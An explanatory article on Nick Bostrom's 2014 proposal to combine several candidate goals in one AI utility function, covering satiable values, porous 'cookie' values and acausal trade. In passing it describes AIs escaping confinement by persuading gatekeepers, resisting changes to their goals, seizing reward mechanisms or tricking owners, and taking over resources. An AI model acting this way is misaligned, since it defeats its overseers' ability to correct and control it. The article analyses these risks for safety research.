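# Utility diversification: Nick Bostrom's proposal to hedge an AI's goals against specification errors

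## The problem before December 2014: giving an AI the right goal

Utility diversification is a proposal for choosing the goal of a superintelligent AI (one that far outperforms people at almost every intellectual task) when its designers are unsure how to specify the right goal. They would combine several candidate goals in one utility function, so that no single error ruins the whole outcome. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, proposed it in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, a working paper dated 19 December 2014. The paper followed his book *Superintelligence* (2014) by about five months, and the book describes most of the problem the paper addresses.

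### Utility functions and the paperclip maximiser

A utility function is a rule that scores outcomes. It takes a description of how the world might turn out and returns a number, and higher numbers count as better. An agent built around such a rule considers each action open to it, estimates how probable each outcome would be if it took that action, and picks the action with the highest average score. Write w for a possible world, E for the agent's evidence, y for an action and U for the utility function. The agent then picks the y that maximises

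Σ_w U(w) · P(w | E, y)

No machine can compute this sum exactly, because there are too many possible worlds. Bostrom treats the calculation as an ideal that an agent approximates, perhaps more closely as it gets more intelligent.

Greater intelligence makes the agent's probability estimates in that formula more accurate and widens the range of actions it can think of and carry out, but it does not improve U. If U omits something the designers care about, a weak agent will probably leave that thing alone because it has no way to trade it away. A strong agent has many more options, and the one that scores best may well sacrifice whatever U omits.

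The standard example is the paperclip maximiser, an AI whose utility rises in direct proportion to the number of paperclips it brings about. With modest abilities, it might run a factory well. If it could overcome any human opposition, it would turn all the matter it could reach into paperclips or equipment for making them, including human bodies, because its utility function gives no value to leaving them intact. Bostrom worries in the paper that an AI could end up with some such arbitrary goal without any programmer intending it, either through a botched attempt to load a complicated goal or because the programmers never clearly specified any goal.

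The programmers also could not count on correcting the mistake later. If they rewrote the goal, fewer paperclips would be made, so the AI would have a reason to stop them. In the book, Bostrom lists protecting existing goals, along with self-preservation and acquiring resources, among the "convergent instrumental" aims, which serve almost any final goal.

Reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise a reward signal, and how well this controls the agent also depends on the agent's ability. While the agent is weak, people can keep it away from the mechanism that delivers the reward, so it has to please them to get any. An agent strong enough to seize the mechanism can get the reward without pleasing them.

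### Limiting what an AI can do, or shaping what it wants

Bostrom sorts the methods for keeping a superintelligence safe into two classes. One of them, capability control, limits what the system can do. Its designers might confine it to a sealed computer, restrict its hardware or its information, reward it for cooperating, or install tripwires that shut it down at signs of dangerous activity. All of these methods have weaknesses. A confined AI that can talk to its gatekeepers may persuade one to let it out. An AI restricted enough to be safe may be too weak to be useful, and then someone else's unrestricted system sets off the explosion in machine intelligence anyway. Bostrom concludes in the book that capability control is "at best, a temporary and auxiliary measure".

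Motivation selection shapes the system's goals so that it would not choose to cause harm even if it could. Safety depends mostly on this method, and the December paper opens with the difficulty of getting it right. Programmers could probably write down the goal of calculating as many digits of pi as possible. But pi has infinitely many digits, and an AI with that goal could always use more computers to calculate them, which creates the same problem as the goal of making paperclips.

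Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004, is at the other extreme. It directs the AI to do what humanity would want if people knew more, had thought for longer and had developed further together. The AI should act only where it can predict those wishes with some confidence and they broadly agree. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent an outcome than to steer the world towards one narrow idea of the good. Bostrom thought CEV might well lead to a favourable result but was "far beyond our ability to code".

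Modest goals, an approach Bostrom calls domesticity, fall between the two. The goal might be, for example, to answer questions accurately and otherwise affect the world as little as possible. That looks easier to write down than a full account of human values, but it still requires a definition of "little" that matches the human sense of which effects are large.

### How value loading could fail

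Value loading means getting the intended goals into an AI, whether by writing them down or by having it learn them. It is hard to time, because an unintelligent system may be unable to represent any goal people would recognise as worthwhile, and a superintelligent one may resist having its goals changed.

The simplest method is direct specification, in which programmers write out the goal or the rules in full. Suppose a programmer wants the AI to promote happiness. No programming language contains "happiness" as a basic term. Defining it through other human concepts doesn't solve the problem, because those concepts must also be defined, ultimately in terms of mathematical operations and the contents of memory. Rules are no easier to specify. Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, from a 1942 short story, forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to allow one to come to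 harm. If that means minimising the probability of harm, Asimov's other two laws never apply, because some available action always changes that probability slightly.

Small errors can also do great damage. Bostrom imagines an AI that maximises pleasure and, for efficiency, strips the minds it creates down to the circuitry that its definition of pleasure requires. If the definition is slightly wrong, the AI fills the universe with computations that feel nothing.

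Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, thought Bostrom had exaggerated the difficulty. In a critique that the online reading guide *Superintelligence 20* (2015) quotes at length, Davis argued that understanding ordinary human ethics is one of the easier problems in AI, and that any machine good at manipulating people would have to solve it. Davis suggested naming a set of admirable people, now dead, and instructing the AI to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of.

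Bostrom and Davis hardly disagree about understanding, since Bostrom expects a superintelligence to grasp human intentions easily. The main issue is motivation, because an AI could know exactly what its makers meant and be indifferent to it. Davis's instruction works on an AI that already cares about following instructions as people intend them, and producing that AI is most of the value-loading problem.

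Value learning takes a different route. The designers fix a criterion that picks out the right values without listing them, and the AI uses its intelligence to work out what they are. Bostrom's illustration is an agent whose final goal is to realise whatever values someone has described in a letter inside a sealed envelope. The agent cannot see the letter, but it can guess. A wish to reduce suffering is a likelier thing to find in there than a wish to cover every lake with plastic bags. In symbols, the agent picks the action y that maximises

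Σ_w P(w | E, y) · Σ_U U(w) · P(V(U) | w)

where V(U) is the statement that utility function U meets the designers' criterion. For each possible world, then, the agent scores that world by every candidate utility function and weights each score by the probability that the candidate is the right one.

Value learning is easy to confuse with utility diversification because both use a weighted sum of several utility functions. The weights in value learning are probabilities, and evidence can shift nearly all the weight onto one candidate. With utility diversification, the designers set the weights by deciding how much each component matters, and new evidence does not change them.

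Value learning does avoid one problem with reinforcement learning. The reading guide's next instalment, *Superintelligence 21* (2015), compares two AIs whose owner calls some of their actions "friendly". A reinforcement learner might try to make the owner say the word as often as possible. A value learner treats the word as evidence about something it can't observe directly, so tricking the owner into saying it would only make the evidence less reliable.

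The weak point is the criterion V. If it refers to the letter as a physical object, the AI could overwrite the letter with something easier to satisfy. The designers would have to specify the letter as it was at a certain time, and would then need a definition of time that the AI could not satisfy by moving the hands of a clock. Ideally they would build all this in before the AI had the concepts to understand it, and V would have to keep referring to the same letter however the AI later revised its picture of the world. Bostrom considered value learning a promising research programme but not yet a usable technique.

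Someone must still decide what to write in the letter. No ethical theory has majority support among philosophers, so most philosophers must be wrong, and past generations approved of things that now look monstrous. Permanently building today's moral convictions into an AI would therefore probably build in some serious mistakes. Bostrom's answer, indirect normativity, is to give the AI a procedure for finding out what is valuable and let it do the reasoning. CEV is his main example. In the book he presents indirect normativity as a way to "hedge". The later proposal also hedges, but by combining several values instead of delegating the choice of values to the AI.

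Designers still have to load CEV's procedure into the AI, so every difficulty with V returns. They also have to choose the procedure, including whose wishes count and what "knowing more" involves, and a bad choice would carry through to everything the AI concludes. Some critics doubt that humanity's many ways of life could blend into one volition. The book's reply is that the AI acts only where wishes agree and otherwise leaves people to settle things themselves. That seems fair, but if informed wishes agree on very little, CEV will do very little.

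### What *Superintelligence* has to say about fallbacks

Bostrom did not present any of these methods as ready for use, but the book already contains one idea for what to do if none is ready in time. A box on "half-baked" ideas describes the Hail Mary approach, named after the desperate long pass in American football. We would give our AI a goal that makes it follow the lead of AIs built by other civilisations, in the hope that some of them have values near ours. Bostrom calls this non-ideal. He still defends exploring such approaches, "not with the intention of using them" but to have something in reserve.

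In the book's chapter on acquiring values, Bostrom does not propose building several candidate goals into one AI. He comes closest in the Hail Mary box, where he remarks that the AI might serve the preferences of different alien superintelligences, weighted by how probable each kind is. He proposes utility diversification as a general response to doubt about an AI's goal in the December paper.

### Values that a small share can satisfy

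The paper also relies on a distinction between goals that a modest amount of resources can almost fully satisfy, which Bostrom calls resource-satiable, and goals that always require more. The paperclip maximiser's goal is insatiable. The goal of making exactly forty-five virtual paperclips, an example from the book, is satiable. So is the goal of an AI that gets 99% of its maximum utility from one reward token and 99% of the remainder from the next. Two tokens bring it to 99.99%, and all the tokens in the universe could add only another hundredth of a percentage point.

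The paper cites a 2010 manuscript by the researcher Carl Shulman, *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, for the idea of satiability. Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist, had argued in 2008 that AIs with very different goals would tend to seek resources, which brings them into conflict with people. Shulman looked at AIs that might win such a conflict but could not be sure of it. Whether such an AI attacks depends on how much it expects to gain from cooperating, compared with what it would gain by winning and lose by failing. Shulman suggested that if nobody can build robustly safe AIs, people could still lower the risk by building ones whose demands take few resources to satisfy.

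Suppose, to use invented numbers, that people credibly offer an AI 1% of all resources, and the alternative is a fight in which it gets everything or nothing. If its utility is proportional to its resources, fighting has the higher expected utility whenever its chance of winning exceeds 1%. If the first 1% of resources yields 99% of its maximum utility, fighting is better only when its chance of winning exceeds 99%. In a later conference abstract, *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique*, Shulman argued that most utility functions would produce some of this caution about resources, and that designers could add more.

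Shulman was writing about what an AI wants, and Bostrom applies the same property to what people want, or at least to "some parts of" it.

The wish that the inhabitants of one planet have good lives is satiable. An AI able to reach a hundred billion galaxies could grant it with a small part of one, and a second galaxy would add almost nothing. The wish for as many happy minds as possible has no such limit, because each additional happy mind adds the same value however many already exist. This wish follows from hedonistic utilitarianism, the theory that only the total of pleasure minus pain matters. An AI that set aside one galaxy in a hundred billion for human purposes would satisfy the first wish almost completely but lose nearly all the value possible under the second. Many people probably hold both wishes to some degree, so satiability doesn't make every partial success a good one. But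 for the satiable part of what people care about, the great loss would be getting nothing.

Bostrom recommends two lines of research in the paper. One would widen the range of values that programmers can encode, with something like CEV as the eventual aim. The other would look for simpler values that are less ideal but have some chance of leading to an acceptable outcome. When the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre that Bostrom directed, announced the draft, it described the work as relevant if people need a solution to the control problem but lack confidence in the one they have. They would then have to decide what goal to give the AI if no first-best goal were ready in time.

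## The December 2014 proposal: combining candidate goals in one utility function

Bostrom proposes utility diversification in Section 7 of the December paper, a section of about two pages. He wrote the first version of the paper on 12 December 2014 and dated the posted version a week later, but the paper remained a draft. The proposal consists of an analogy, a formula from earlier in the paper and a few restrictions. Bostrom says little about how an AI with a diversified utility function would behave, but simple cases give a fair idea.

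### Mixing priors and mixing goals

The analogy is with choosing a prior, the probabilities an AI gives to hypotheses before it has any evidence. Designers could pick a single prior they like, such as the Solomonoff prior, which favours hypotheses that a short computer program can express. But this prior depends on the programming language and leaves out universes that no program could compute. An AI that initially gives such a universe a probability of zero can never come to believe in it, because updating on evidence multiplies the starting probability.

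Bostrom's alternative is a mixture prior, which averages several priors. It might include Solomonoff priors in different languages, a "speed prior" that favours hypotheses a computer can work through quickly, and a prior that allows for an uncomputable universe. Averaging gives some true hypotheses a lower starting probability. A hypothesis that starts at one in a thousand needs evidence that is about a thousand times more likely if it is true than if it is false to reach even odds. A superintelligence could probably gather that much evidence easily, so this is a small drawback compared with being unable to learn something important at all.

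Bostrom applies the same reasoning to goals. If human values are resource-satiable and the AI controls astronomical resources, ensuring that the AI gives those values some weight may matter more than ensuring that it gives weight to nothing else. Designers who cannot settle on one goal would combine the leading candidates in a mixture utility function "rather than putting all the chips on one favorite".

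The analogy between mixing priors and mixing utility functions weakens over time. As evidence comes in, bad priors lose their influence and including them does less harm, but a bad component in a utility function keeps its weight permanently, and the AI keeps devoting resources to it. Bostrom accepts this as "some fractional dilution" of what humanity could otherwise have had. The loss may be tiny for satiable values, but it is a non-negligible fraction of the total for insatiable ones.

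Bostrom also says designers should leave out any component that might contain evil or anti-humane values and add only ones that are "at worst neutral". This is harder to judge than it sounds, because a goal very close to human values can contain an error that makes it worse than neutral. The method doesn't define difficult concepts, so designers should first define their values as well as they can, or specify a mechanism for loading them, and use a mixture only if they can't agree on one version they trust. Bostrom would prefer indirect normativity if it were feasible, though designers with several plausible versions of it could mix those too.

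### The formula

Bostrom gives one formula for a mixture. U1 is the main goal and U2 is an extra component that always lies between 0 and 1:

U = U1(1 + γU2) + εU2, if U1 ≥ 0

U = U1(1 + γ − γU2) + εU2, otherwise

Bostrom introduces this formula for porous values, but in section 7 he offers it as a way to add any bounded component (U2) to a main goal (U1) that may have no upper limit. The weight γ (gamma), which is zero or more, sets how much U2 matters. If γ is 0.1 and U1 is positive, fully satisfying U2 raises the AI's score by about 10%.

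The second line covers negative values of U1. If the first line applied to them, a higher U2 would multiply a negative number by a larger factor and lower the score, so the AI would have a reason to keep U2 down. In the second line, the multiplier falls from 1 + γ to 1 as U2 rises from 0 to 1, so a higher U2 raises the score. When U1 is exactly zero, both products are zero, and the last term, which contains a tiny positive number ε (epsilon), gives the AI some reason to pursue U2.

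Because U2 multiplies U1, satisfying U2 is worth a percentage of U1, however large U1 is. Suppose the designers instead added 0.1 × U2 to U1. If U1 counts paperclips and the AI could make 10^40 of them, satisfying U2 completely would be worth a tenth of one paperclip. The designers could choose a larger weight, but to choose it well they would need to know how large U1 might get, and if U1 is misspecified they may not know what it measures. With multiplication, the AI will give up the same fraction of its paperclips for U2 whether it can make a thousand or 10^40.

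This works only if U2 can vary by a reasonable amount. Bostrom considers a version of U2 that could vary by at most 10^−200. At γ = 0.1, it would have practically no effect on what the AI did.

### How much a failed AI would leave for people

In an example that is not from the paper, the designers meant U1 to be coherent extrapolated volition, but by mistake it counts paperclips. U2 correctly measures human welfare. The number of paperclips is proportional to the share of resources the AI spends on them, so using everything for paperclips gives a U1 score of 1.

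Suppose first that U2 is 1 if people receive at least a share c of all resources, and 0 if they receive less. Providing for people scores (1 − c)(1 + γ), and the AI will do it whenever that exceeds 1, which means whenever

γ > c/(1 − c)

If people need one galaxy in 10^11, a weight γ barely above 10^−11 is enough. If γ were 0.1, the AI would give up any share smaller than one eleventh.

Now let U2 simply equal h, the share of resources that people get. The AI maximises

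(1 − h)(1 + γh)

Moving the first small amount of resources from paperclips to people loses 1 unit of utility per unit moved and gains γ. People therefore get resources only if γ is greater than 1. Their share is then (γ − 1)/2γ, which is a quarter when γ is 2 and stays below a half however large γ becomes. A weight of 0.1, which was more than generous in the satiable case, gives people nothing here.

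A plain weighted sum of two such linear goals does even worse as a hedge. If one goal has a weight of 0.51 and the other 0.49, each unit of resources adds slightly more utility when the AI uses it for the first goal, so the AI puts everything into that goal and nothing into the second.

Giving each goal diminishing returns could produce a split. For example, if each component is the logarithm of its goal's share of resources, the AI divides resources in proportion to the weights, 51 to 49. But the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so this AI would also sacrifice almost anything to remove even a tiny chance of either share falling to zero. Whether a mixture spreads the risk, and what the AI gives up to do so, depends at least as much on the shape of the components as on their weights.

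### Goals that no share can satisfy

Bostrom's case for mixing insatiable goals is weaker and rests mainly on the possibility that one physical structure could serve two goals at once. He imagines that the value of the world is proportional to the number of "duck-like" things in it, and that nobody knows whether "duck-like" means walking like a duck or quacking like one. Designers who pick a meaning at random have a 50% chance of the best possible world and a 50% chance of a worthless one. If they instead have the AI value both properties, it might find a design that is nearly ideal for each.

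Suppose, for illustration, that the best combined design is 90% as good at walking as a pure walker and 90% as good at quacking as a pure quacker. Under an equal sum it scores 1.8 and a pure design scores 1, so the AI builds the combined one. The world then has 0.9 of its maximum value whichever meaning is right, compared with an average of 0.5 from picking one meaning at random. If the best combined design were only 40% as good on each, it would score 0.8. The AI would then fill the world with one pure design, and the outcome would again depend on whether that design fit the right meaning.

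The benefit therefore depends on how compatible the goals are. One body can both walk and quack, but one galaxy probably couldn't hold both the greatest possible number of happy minds and the greatest possible expanse of untouched wilderness. The duck case is also where indirect normativity looks most attractive, because an AI that valued whatever "duck-like" really means would have a reason to find out, and could then build the ideal design.

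### Features that every candidate omits

A mixture can protect against an error that appears in only one of its components. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI that controls two railway switches. People assign a value of 0.9 to letting both trains go straight, 0.7 or 0.4 to making one turn, depending on which one, and 0 to making both turn, which causes a crash. The AI's utility function matches these values except that it scores the crash at 1, so the AI causes the crash. Averaging this faulty function with two correct ones lowers the crash's score to about 0.33 and leaves going straight at 0.9, so the AI lets both trains go straight.

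Averaging can't help if all three candidate functions contain the same mistake. If each has a 30% chance of lacking something vital, and the omissions are independent, the chance that all three lack it is under 3%. If one blind spot in the designers' thinking causes all the omissions, the chance is still 30%. Candidates written by the same people, at the same time and with the same concepts, seem likely to share many blind spots.

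The omission could be something nobody thinks of as a value. In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky (2009) imagines a mind that has nearly all of human morality but lacks boredom, the wish not to repeat the same thing forever. It finds one excellent experience and replays it until the end of time. He also imagines a mind that keeps feeling it has made a discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, without having done any of these, and an AI that makes real discoveries but has nobody conscious to enjoy them.

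A mixture can fail in these cases even when its components omit different things. Suppose one component includes consciousness but not boredom, and another includes boredom but not consciousness. If both are satiable, the AI can satisfy each in its own region, with conscious beings repeating one moment in the first and a varied civilisation that feels nothing in the second. By Yudkowsky's standards, both regions are nearly worthless. To avoid this, either at least one component has to be adequate by itself, or the AI has to need fewer resources to satisfy both in the same place, as with the ducks.

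How fragile values are is still disputed. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses one argument for fragility in an essay from the series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. Two utility functions may agree in familiar situations, but an extreme optimiser searches far outside them, where the agreement can break down. Carlsmith does not consider this conclusive evidence that a utility function must be exactly right, because the argument still needs an explanation of when and why the agreement fails.

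Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, give one such explanation for omitted features. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world, limited resources force trade-offs between them, and the AI's goal includes only some. They prove that if the AI's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. This is because if an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the AI could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute its goal includes.

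A mixture utility function is still a single goal, and the outcome in this model depends on the full list of attributes that its components mention. Adding a component helps if it mentions an attribute that the others omit. The AI drives any attribute missing from the list to its minimum, provided that more of at least one listed attribute always increases the AI's utility. In Bostrom's formula, a main goal that counts paperclips is enough to meet this condition.

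That does not prove that people end up worse off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that human utility eventually falls below any given level if pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it impossible or undesirable, and if at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough. Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), finds these conditions both too weak and too strong. In Neth's example, people care equally about happiness and beauty, but the AI maximises only happiness. The result is about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty, which is a loss if the world started with 3 units of each but a small gain if it started with 2 of each. The conditions also exclude every utility function with a lower limit, including any on a scale from 0 to 1, like Bostrom's U2.

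Neth replaces them with a condition that seems easier to accept. The condition is that some omitted feature is above its minimum today, and any world where it fell to that minimum would be worse than today's. Under this condition, maximising the incomplete goal eventually does more harm than doing nothing. Neth also considers using several proxies together and warns that they can all miss a feature that nobody can measure.

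Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, in their model, the world converges on the best feasible state if the AI holds the unmentioned attributes constant and people keep updating its goal. Neth objects that people would need to measure the very things they used a proxy to avoid measuring. An older problem is that a superintelligence would have a reason to stop people from changing its goal. Utility diversification matters most when the designers get only one attempt, because no later update can add what they forgot.

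### Weights need a common scale

Cross and colleagues show that even an AI that values everything people value can produce a bad outcome if it trades those things off at different rates than people do. In their example, a restaurant AI cares about the number of meals served and about customer satisfaction. With the wrong trade-off, it buys the cheapest ingredients and gives up satisfaction entirely to serve as many meals as possible. They prove that a trade-off error can reduce human value to a given level exactly when some efficient outcome is that bad. An outcome is efficient if nothing can improve without something else getting worse. Their proof establishes that such errors exist, but they don't estimate how likely they are.

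Choosing the weights is difficult partly because utility functions have no natural unit. Multiplying every score in a utility function by a thousand doesn't change the behavior of an agent with only that goal, but it gives the goal a thousand times as much weight in a plain sum with other goals. Equal weights are therefore meaningless until someone puts the components on a common scale.

A scale that looks reasonable now may also stop being so. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, considers a goal that adds a population's total wellbeing to its average wellbeing. The weights might suit the present population, but if technology allowed a vastly larger one, the total would grow so much that the average would hardly affect any decision. Eckersley argues that more elaborate methods, such as an imaginary parliament of ethical theories or a function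 that favours whichever goal is doing worst, all contain some version of this exchange-rate problem.

Bostrom's formula avoids part of this problem. Multiplying U1 by a thousand leaves the AI's behaviour unchanged apart from the effect of the minute ε term, but adding a constant to U1 does change it. In the paperclip example with γ = 0.1, the AI would give up as much as one eleventh of its resources to satisfy people. Adding 9 to every value of U1 would raise that limit to ten elevenths, though it would make no difference to an AI that had only that goal. Subtracting 1 instead, so that the best reachable outcome scores zero, would reduce it to almost nothing, because U2 would then matter only through the ε term.

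A utility function that counts paperclips is zero when there are none, but it is much less clear which possible future should score zero under coherent extrapolated volition. If U1 has failed in some unknown way, the designers can't know where its zero lies. They could therefore choose γ carefully and still have little idea how much protection it provides.

### A satisfied component does not restrain the AI

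Even if everything works and the paperclip AI sets aside one galaxy for people, U1 still gives it a reason to use the rest of the universe for paperclips. Once U2 is satisfied, the AI has no further reason to help people. It would take over every other resource, including anything people cared about that U2 did not cover, and they would have no say.

Using only satiable components would help. Carlsmith asks whether designers could make an AI's values "saturate" in this way, and an AI whose goals were all fully satisfied would have no reason to take the last resources from everything else. But it could rarely be certain that its goals were satisfied or would stay satisfied. Even if it were 99.9% sure, more computers might let it check again and more territory might let it guard against accidents. Unless its utility function penalized taking these things, even a tiny increase in probability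 would be reason enough to take them.

J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds a related tendency in agents whose desires are chosen at random. Rationality biases them towards choices that leave less to chance and towards preserving their current desires. This bias doesn't prove that every such agent would try to seize the world. A satiable AI also still has reason to be cautious, as Shulman points out, because it has little to gain from a fight it might lose. This is less reassuring if the AI is powerful enough to take what it wants at almost no risk.

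The usual reply is that maximising utility does not by itself make an agent seek resources. A utility function can score actions as well as outcomes. A trading AI could receive a utility of 1 for choosing the most profitable legal trade and 0 for anything else, which leaves it no reason to break the law for a larger profit. Chess programs consider only legal moves and do not try to acquire more computers, yet they play far better than any person.

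This is right about utility functions in general, but a mixture weakens the restraint. Suppose U2 is 1 if the paperclip AI stays inside its own factory and 0 if it leaves, and the factory can make only a billionth of the paperclips the AI could make by taking everything. Under Bostrom's formula, the AI stays inside only if γ is greater than about a billion. A modest weight that would lead the AI to leave a galaxy for people would not keep it in its factory. For the restriction to hold when the main goal always favors getting more, it has to limit which actions the AI considers at all, as the rules of chess do. The designers would then have to specify which actions are off limits, which raises the same difficulty as defining a small effect on the world for domesticity.

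## Porous values: a cheap goal meant to win help from other AIs

Bostrom designed the mixture formula to add one particular goal, which our AI could not satisfy by itself but AIs built by other civilisations could satisfy using almost none of their resources. They would do so in exchange for some influence over what our AI does. If a few of them cared about people, they would use their part of that influence to help us. This is a new version of the Hail Mary approach, in which our AI follows the lead of AIs elsewhere. The paper begins with three older versions.

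### Earlier versions of the Hail Mary

In the original version, our AI copies the physical structures it believes alien superintelligences would build. It wouldn't know those structures exactly, so the programmers would have to define what counts as a close approximation. To a human, a large person looks more like a small person than like a cylinder with the large person's size and mass, but the cylinder might be the closer match by a crude physical measure. The programmers would also have to express space, time and matter in code.

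Another version has our AI do what alien AIs would tell it to do if it could ask them. Our AI imagines a message appearing in front of an alien AI, with a description of our AI's situation and a request for the source code of a program to run. Without sending the message, our AI works out what the reply would be and acts on it. This avoids the problem of measuring similarity and draws on the alien AI's greater skill at encoding values. A generous alien AI might reply with a program that implements the coherent extrapolated volition of the civilisation asking, while a selfish one might reply with a program that serves its own goals.

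For this version, programmers would need a way to pick out superintelligent agents inside a world model that our AI hasn't developed yet, and an interface for questioning them. They would also have to define what an agent "would" say in a situation it will probably never face.

In the simplest version, our AI looks for "beacons", distinctive signatures that alien AIs have actually built because they expected some young civilisation's AI to search for them. This removes the need for an imaginary conversation, but the builders would know little about the civilisation they were helping and might be unable to help particular people on Earth. They might also waste resources on extra beacons to gain more influence.

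Readers discussing the book in *Superintelligence 21* raised two further problems. If every civilisation used a Hail Mary, there would be no original values to follow. And the most accurate way to predict an alien civilisation might be to simulate its members' minds in full, which could mean creating and mistreating vast numbers of conscious beings. One reader preferred to aim the method at a slightly different humanity that had taken AI safety seriously and waited a few hundred years, but suspected this would be hard to formalise.

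### The cookie and the trade

A porous value covers a vast region but takes very few resources to satisfy in each part of it. Bostrom compares it to a sponge, which takes up a lot of space but leaves most of it free. In the main example, our AI wants at least one "cookie", such as a particular 1 Mb data file, in every Hubble volume (roughly the part of the universe visible from one place). Our AI can't reach a Hubble volume controlled by an alien AI, but the alien AI would lose practically nothing by storing the file there.

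Our AI and the alien AI can't communicate, so any exchange between them has to be an acausal trade. Suppose the alien AI values sculptures. It reasons that young civilisations probably build AIs that want cookies, and it works out what the cookie is likely to be. It also predicts that such an AI will make sculptures only if it expects AIs that value sculptures to make cookies, so it makes a cookie. Our AI estimates which alien AIs exist, what they want and whether they would have made cookies. It then uses some of its resources to make sculptures in a place the alien AI will never see.

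Neither AI can check that the other kept the bargain. No existing cookie would disappear if our AI kept all its resources, so an AI that considers only the physical effects of its actions would see no reason to give any up. The trade therefore works only between agents that take account of how well others can predict them. If our AI were disposed to cheat, a good predictor would expect that and make no cookie.

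People benefit if some of the alien AIs want them to, perhaps because those AIs care about existing individuals or respect the biological civilisations that superintelligences come from. Such an AI knows nothing about anyone on Earth, but it can use its influence to have our AI look after the local inhabitants, whom our AI does know about. The programmers therefore only have to define a cookie, not human welfare, because they rely on alien AIs to care about people.

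That makes the cookie a possible hedge. If the main goal was supposed to be coherent extrapolated volition but turned out to be paperclips, the AI might have no interest in acausal trade, perhaps because it values only paperclips it made itself. The cookie would still give it a reason to please alien AIs. If the main goal worked, the cookie might be redundant, since an AI following humanity's informed wishes could decide to trade anyway. Bostrom adds that sharing some influence with other civilisations might be nice for its own sake, and might make them more likely to do the same.

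### How many galaxies people might get

The paper estimates how much people could gain from a paperclip maximiser that can reach 10^11 galaxies. The weight γ is 0.1, and U2 is the fraction of independently originating alien AIs that make a cookie. Without trade, none of them do. Suppose trade would persuade 1% of them, raising U2 from 0 to 0.01. If paperclips are proportional to galaxies, and leaving aside the tiny ε term, the AI will give up x galaxies as long as

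(10^11 − x)(1 + 0.1 × 0.01) ≥ 10^11

x ≤ 10^11 × (1 − 1/1.001) ≈ 10^8

Bostrom gives the figure as 10^9, which is ten times too high. The formula yields about that when γ is 1, so he seems to have left the weight out of the calculation.

The rest of the estimate is deliberately pessimistic. The alien AIs capture only 1% of what our AI would have been willing to give up, which is 10^6 galaxies. Only 1% of those AIs have any human-friendly values, which leaves 10^4. Human-friendly values have only 1% of the decision power in those AIs, so people get 100 galaxies. The paper's figure is a thousand, but the difference hardly affects the argument, because a small part of one galaxy would be enough for the satiable things people want.

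A more important assumption, made in a parenthesis, is that the other alien AIs are, on net, indifferent to people. An alien AI that wanted people to suffer could make a cookie as easily as a friendly AI could, and would gain influence by doing so. That could break Bostrom's rule against harmful components, because although a data file is neutral in itself, the effect of wanting one depends on who supplies it.

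### Designing the cookie

A cookie has to take few resources to make, be easy for human programmers to specify, and be unlikely to appear as a by-product of something else. It should also be easy for a superintelligence to guess but hard for a human-level civilisation to discover, which might make cookies without being able to offer anything in return. A data file looks promising because a program may be able to recognise one without assuming much about physics.

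Guessing the file is harder. Bostrom suggests looking for a semi-obscure Schelling point, an option that separate parties choose because each expects the others to choose it, but he doesn't propose an actual file. The alien AI could try a septillion (10^24) different cookies if each took no more resources than a floppy disk, so it needn't be certain which file is right. But 10^24 guesses cover only about 80 bits of uncertainty, and a 1 Mb file contains at least a million bits, so the alien AI would have to infer almost all of the contents by reasoning.

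The programmers also have to decide how U2 counts cookies. If U2 is the fraction of Hubble volumes that contain a cookie, the incentive disappears when superintelligences are extremely rare, because all of them together could hardly raise U2. Counting the fraction of superintelligences that make a cookie solves this problem, but it gives each alien AI a reason to increase its share by copying itself. In the worst case, alien AIs would use as many resources competing for influence as the influence was worth.

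Bostrom's remedy for copying is an origin filter, which counts only superintelligences that no other superintelligence created. An AI could still increase its own weight by preventing rivals from arising. The programmers could therefore also exclude any AI that our AI could have affected, though this slightly raises the chance that none qualifies. Other filters might select for friendliness. If AIs that began as something like emulated brains were more likely to care about people than AIs that came from genetic algorithms, U2 could count only those that began as emulations or something similar. Bostrom offers this comparison as an illustration and doesn't claim it is true.

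Having too many eligible traders would also be a problem. Our AI has limited influence to give away, so in a very large universe each alien AI's share could shrink until it was worth no more than the cookie. The suggested solution is to limit U2 to a catchment area, such as the N closest AIs. A fixed volume of space would be a worse choice, because nobody knows within many orders of magnitude how common alien AIs are.

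There may also be many AIs that want cookies. If alien AIs are already making our AI's kind of cookie for someone else, our AI gets what it wants without giving anything in return. Some trade would survive, because nobody would make cookies if every AI that wanted them relied on others to trade for them, but there might be very little. An exclusivity clause would count a cookie only if its maker built it specifically to trade with our AI. One way to define this is to require one more cookie of type K than there would have been if our AI had wanted type K′ instead.

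These repairs remove much of the simplicity that made the cookie attractive. The origin filter needs a way to recognise superintelligences and trace their causes, and the exclusivity clause needs a definition of what would have happened otherwise. The version in which our AI asks for instructions had similar difficulties.

### Why human DNA would not work

The cookie could be the human genome, with some tolerance for individual variation. An AI built by a species very similar to ours could find the sequence in its makers' DNA, while an AI with a different origin would have far too many possible genomes to search. Our AI would then trade only with AIs from human-like civilisations, which might be more likely to have human-friendly values.

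Bostrom shows that this fails whether the universe is small or large. If the universe is small and thinly populated, probably no other species shares our DNA, so nobody can make the cookie. A universe large enough for some species to share our DNA also contains enough other species to cover the range of plausible genomes, and many of them have AIs that want cookies based on their own DNA. An alien AI looking for a trading partner could then choose almost any plausible genome and expect that some AI somewhere wanted the matching cookie. A cookie takes so few resources to make that the alien AI could also try a great many genomes. AIs with no connection to human-like species could therefore join the trade, and the cookie would no longer select for similar origins.

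### Whether anyone would trade

Even a well-designed cookie achieves nothing unless other superintelligences exist, acausal trade between them works, and some of them care about people. Bostrom suggests that, even if nobody attempts a Hail Mary, the future may go well only if acausal trade settles into a generally cooperative pattern. That may be true, but needing such a pattern doesn't make it more likely.

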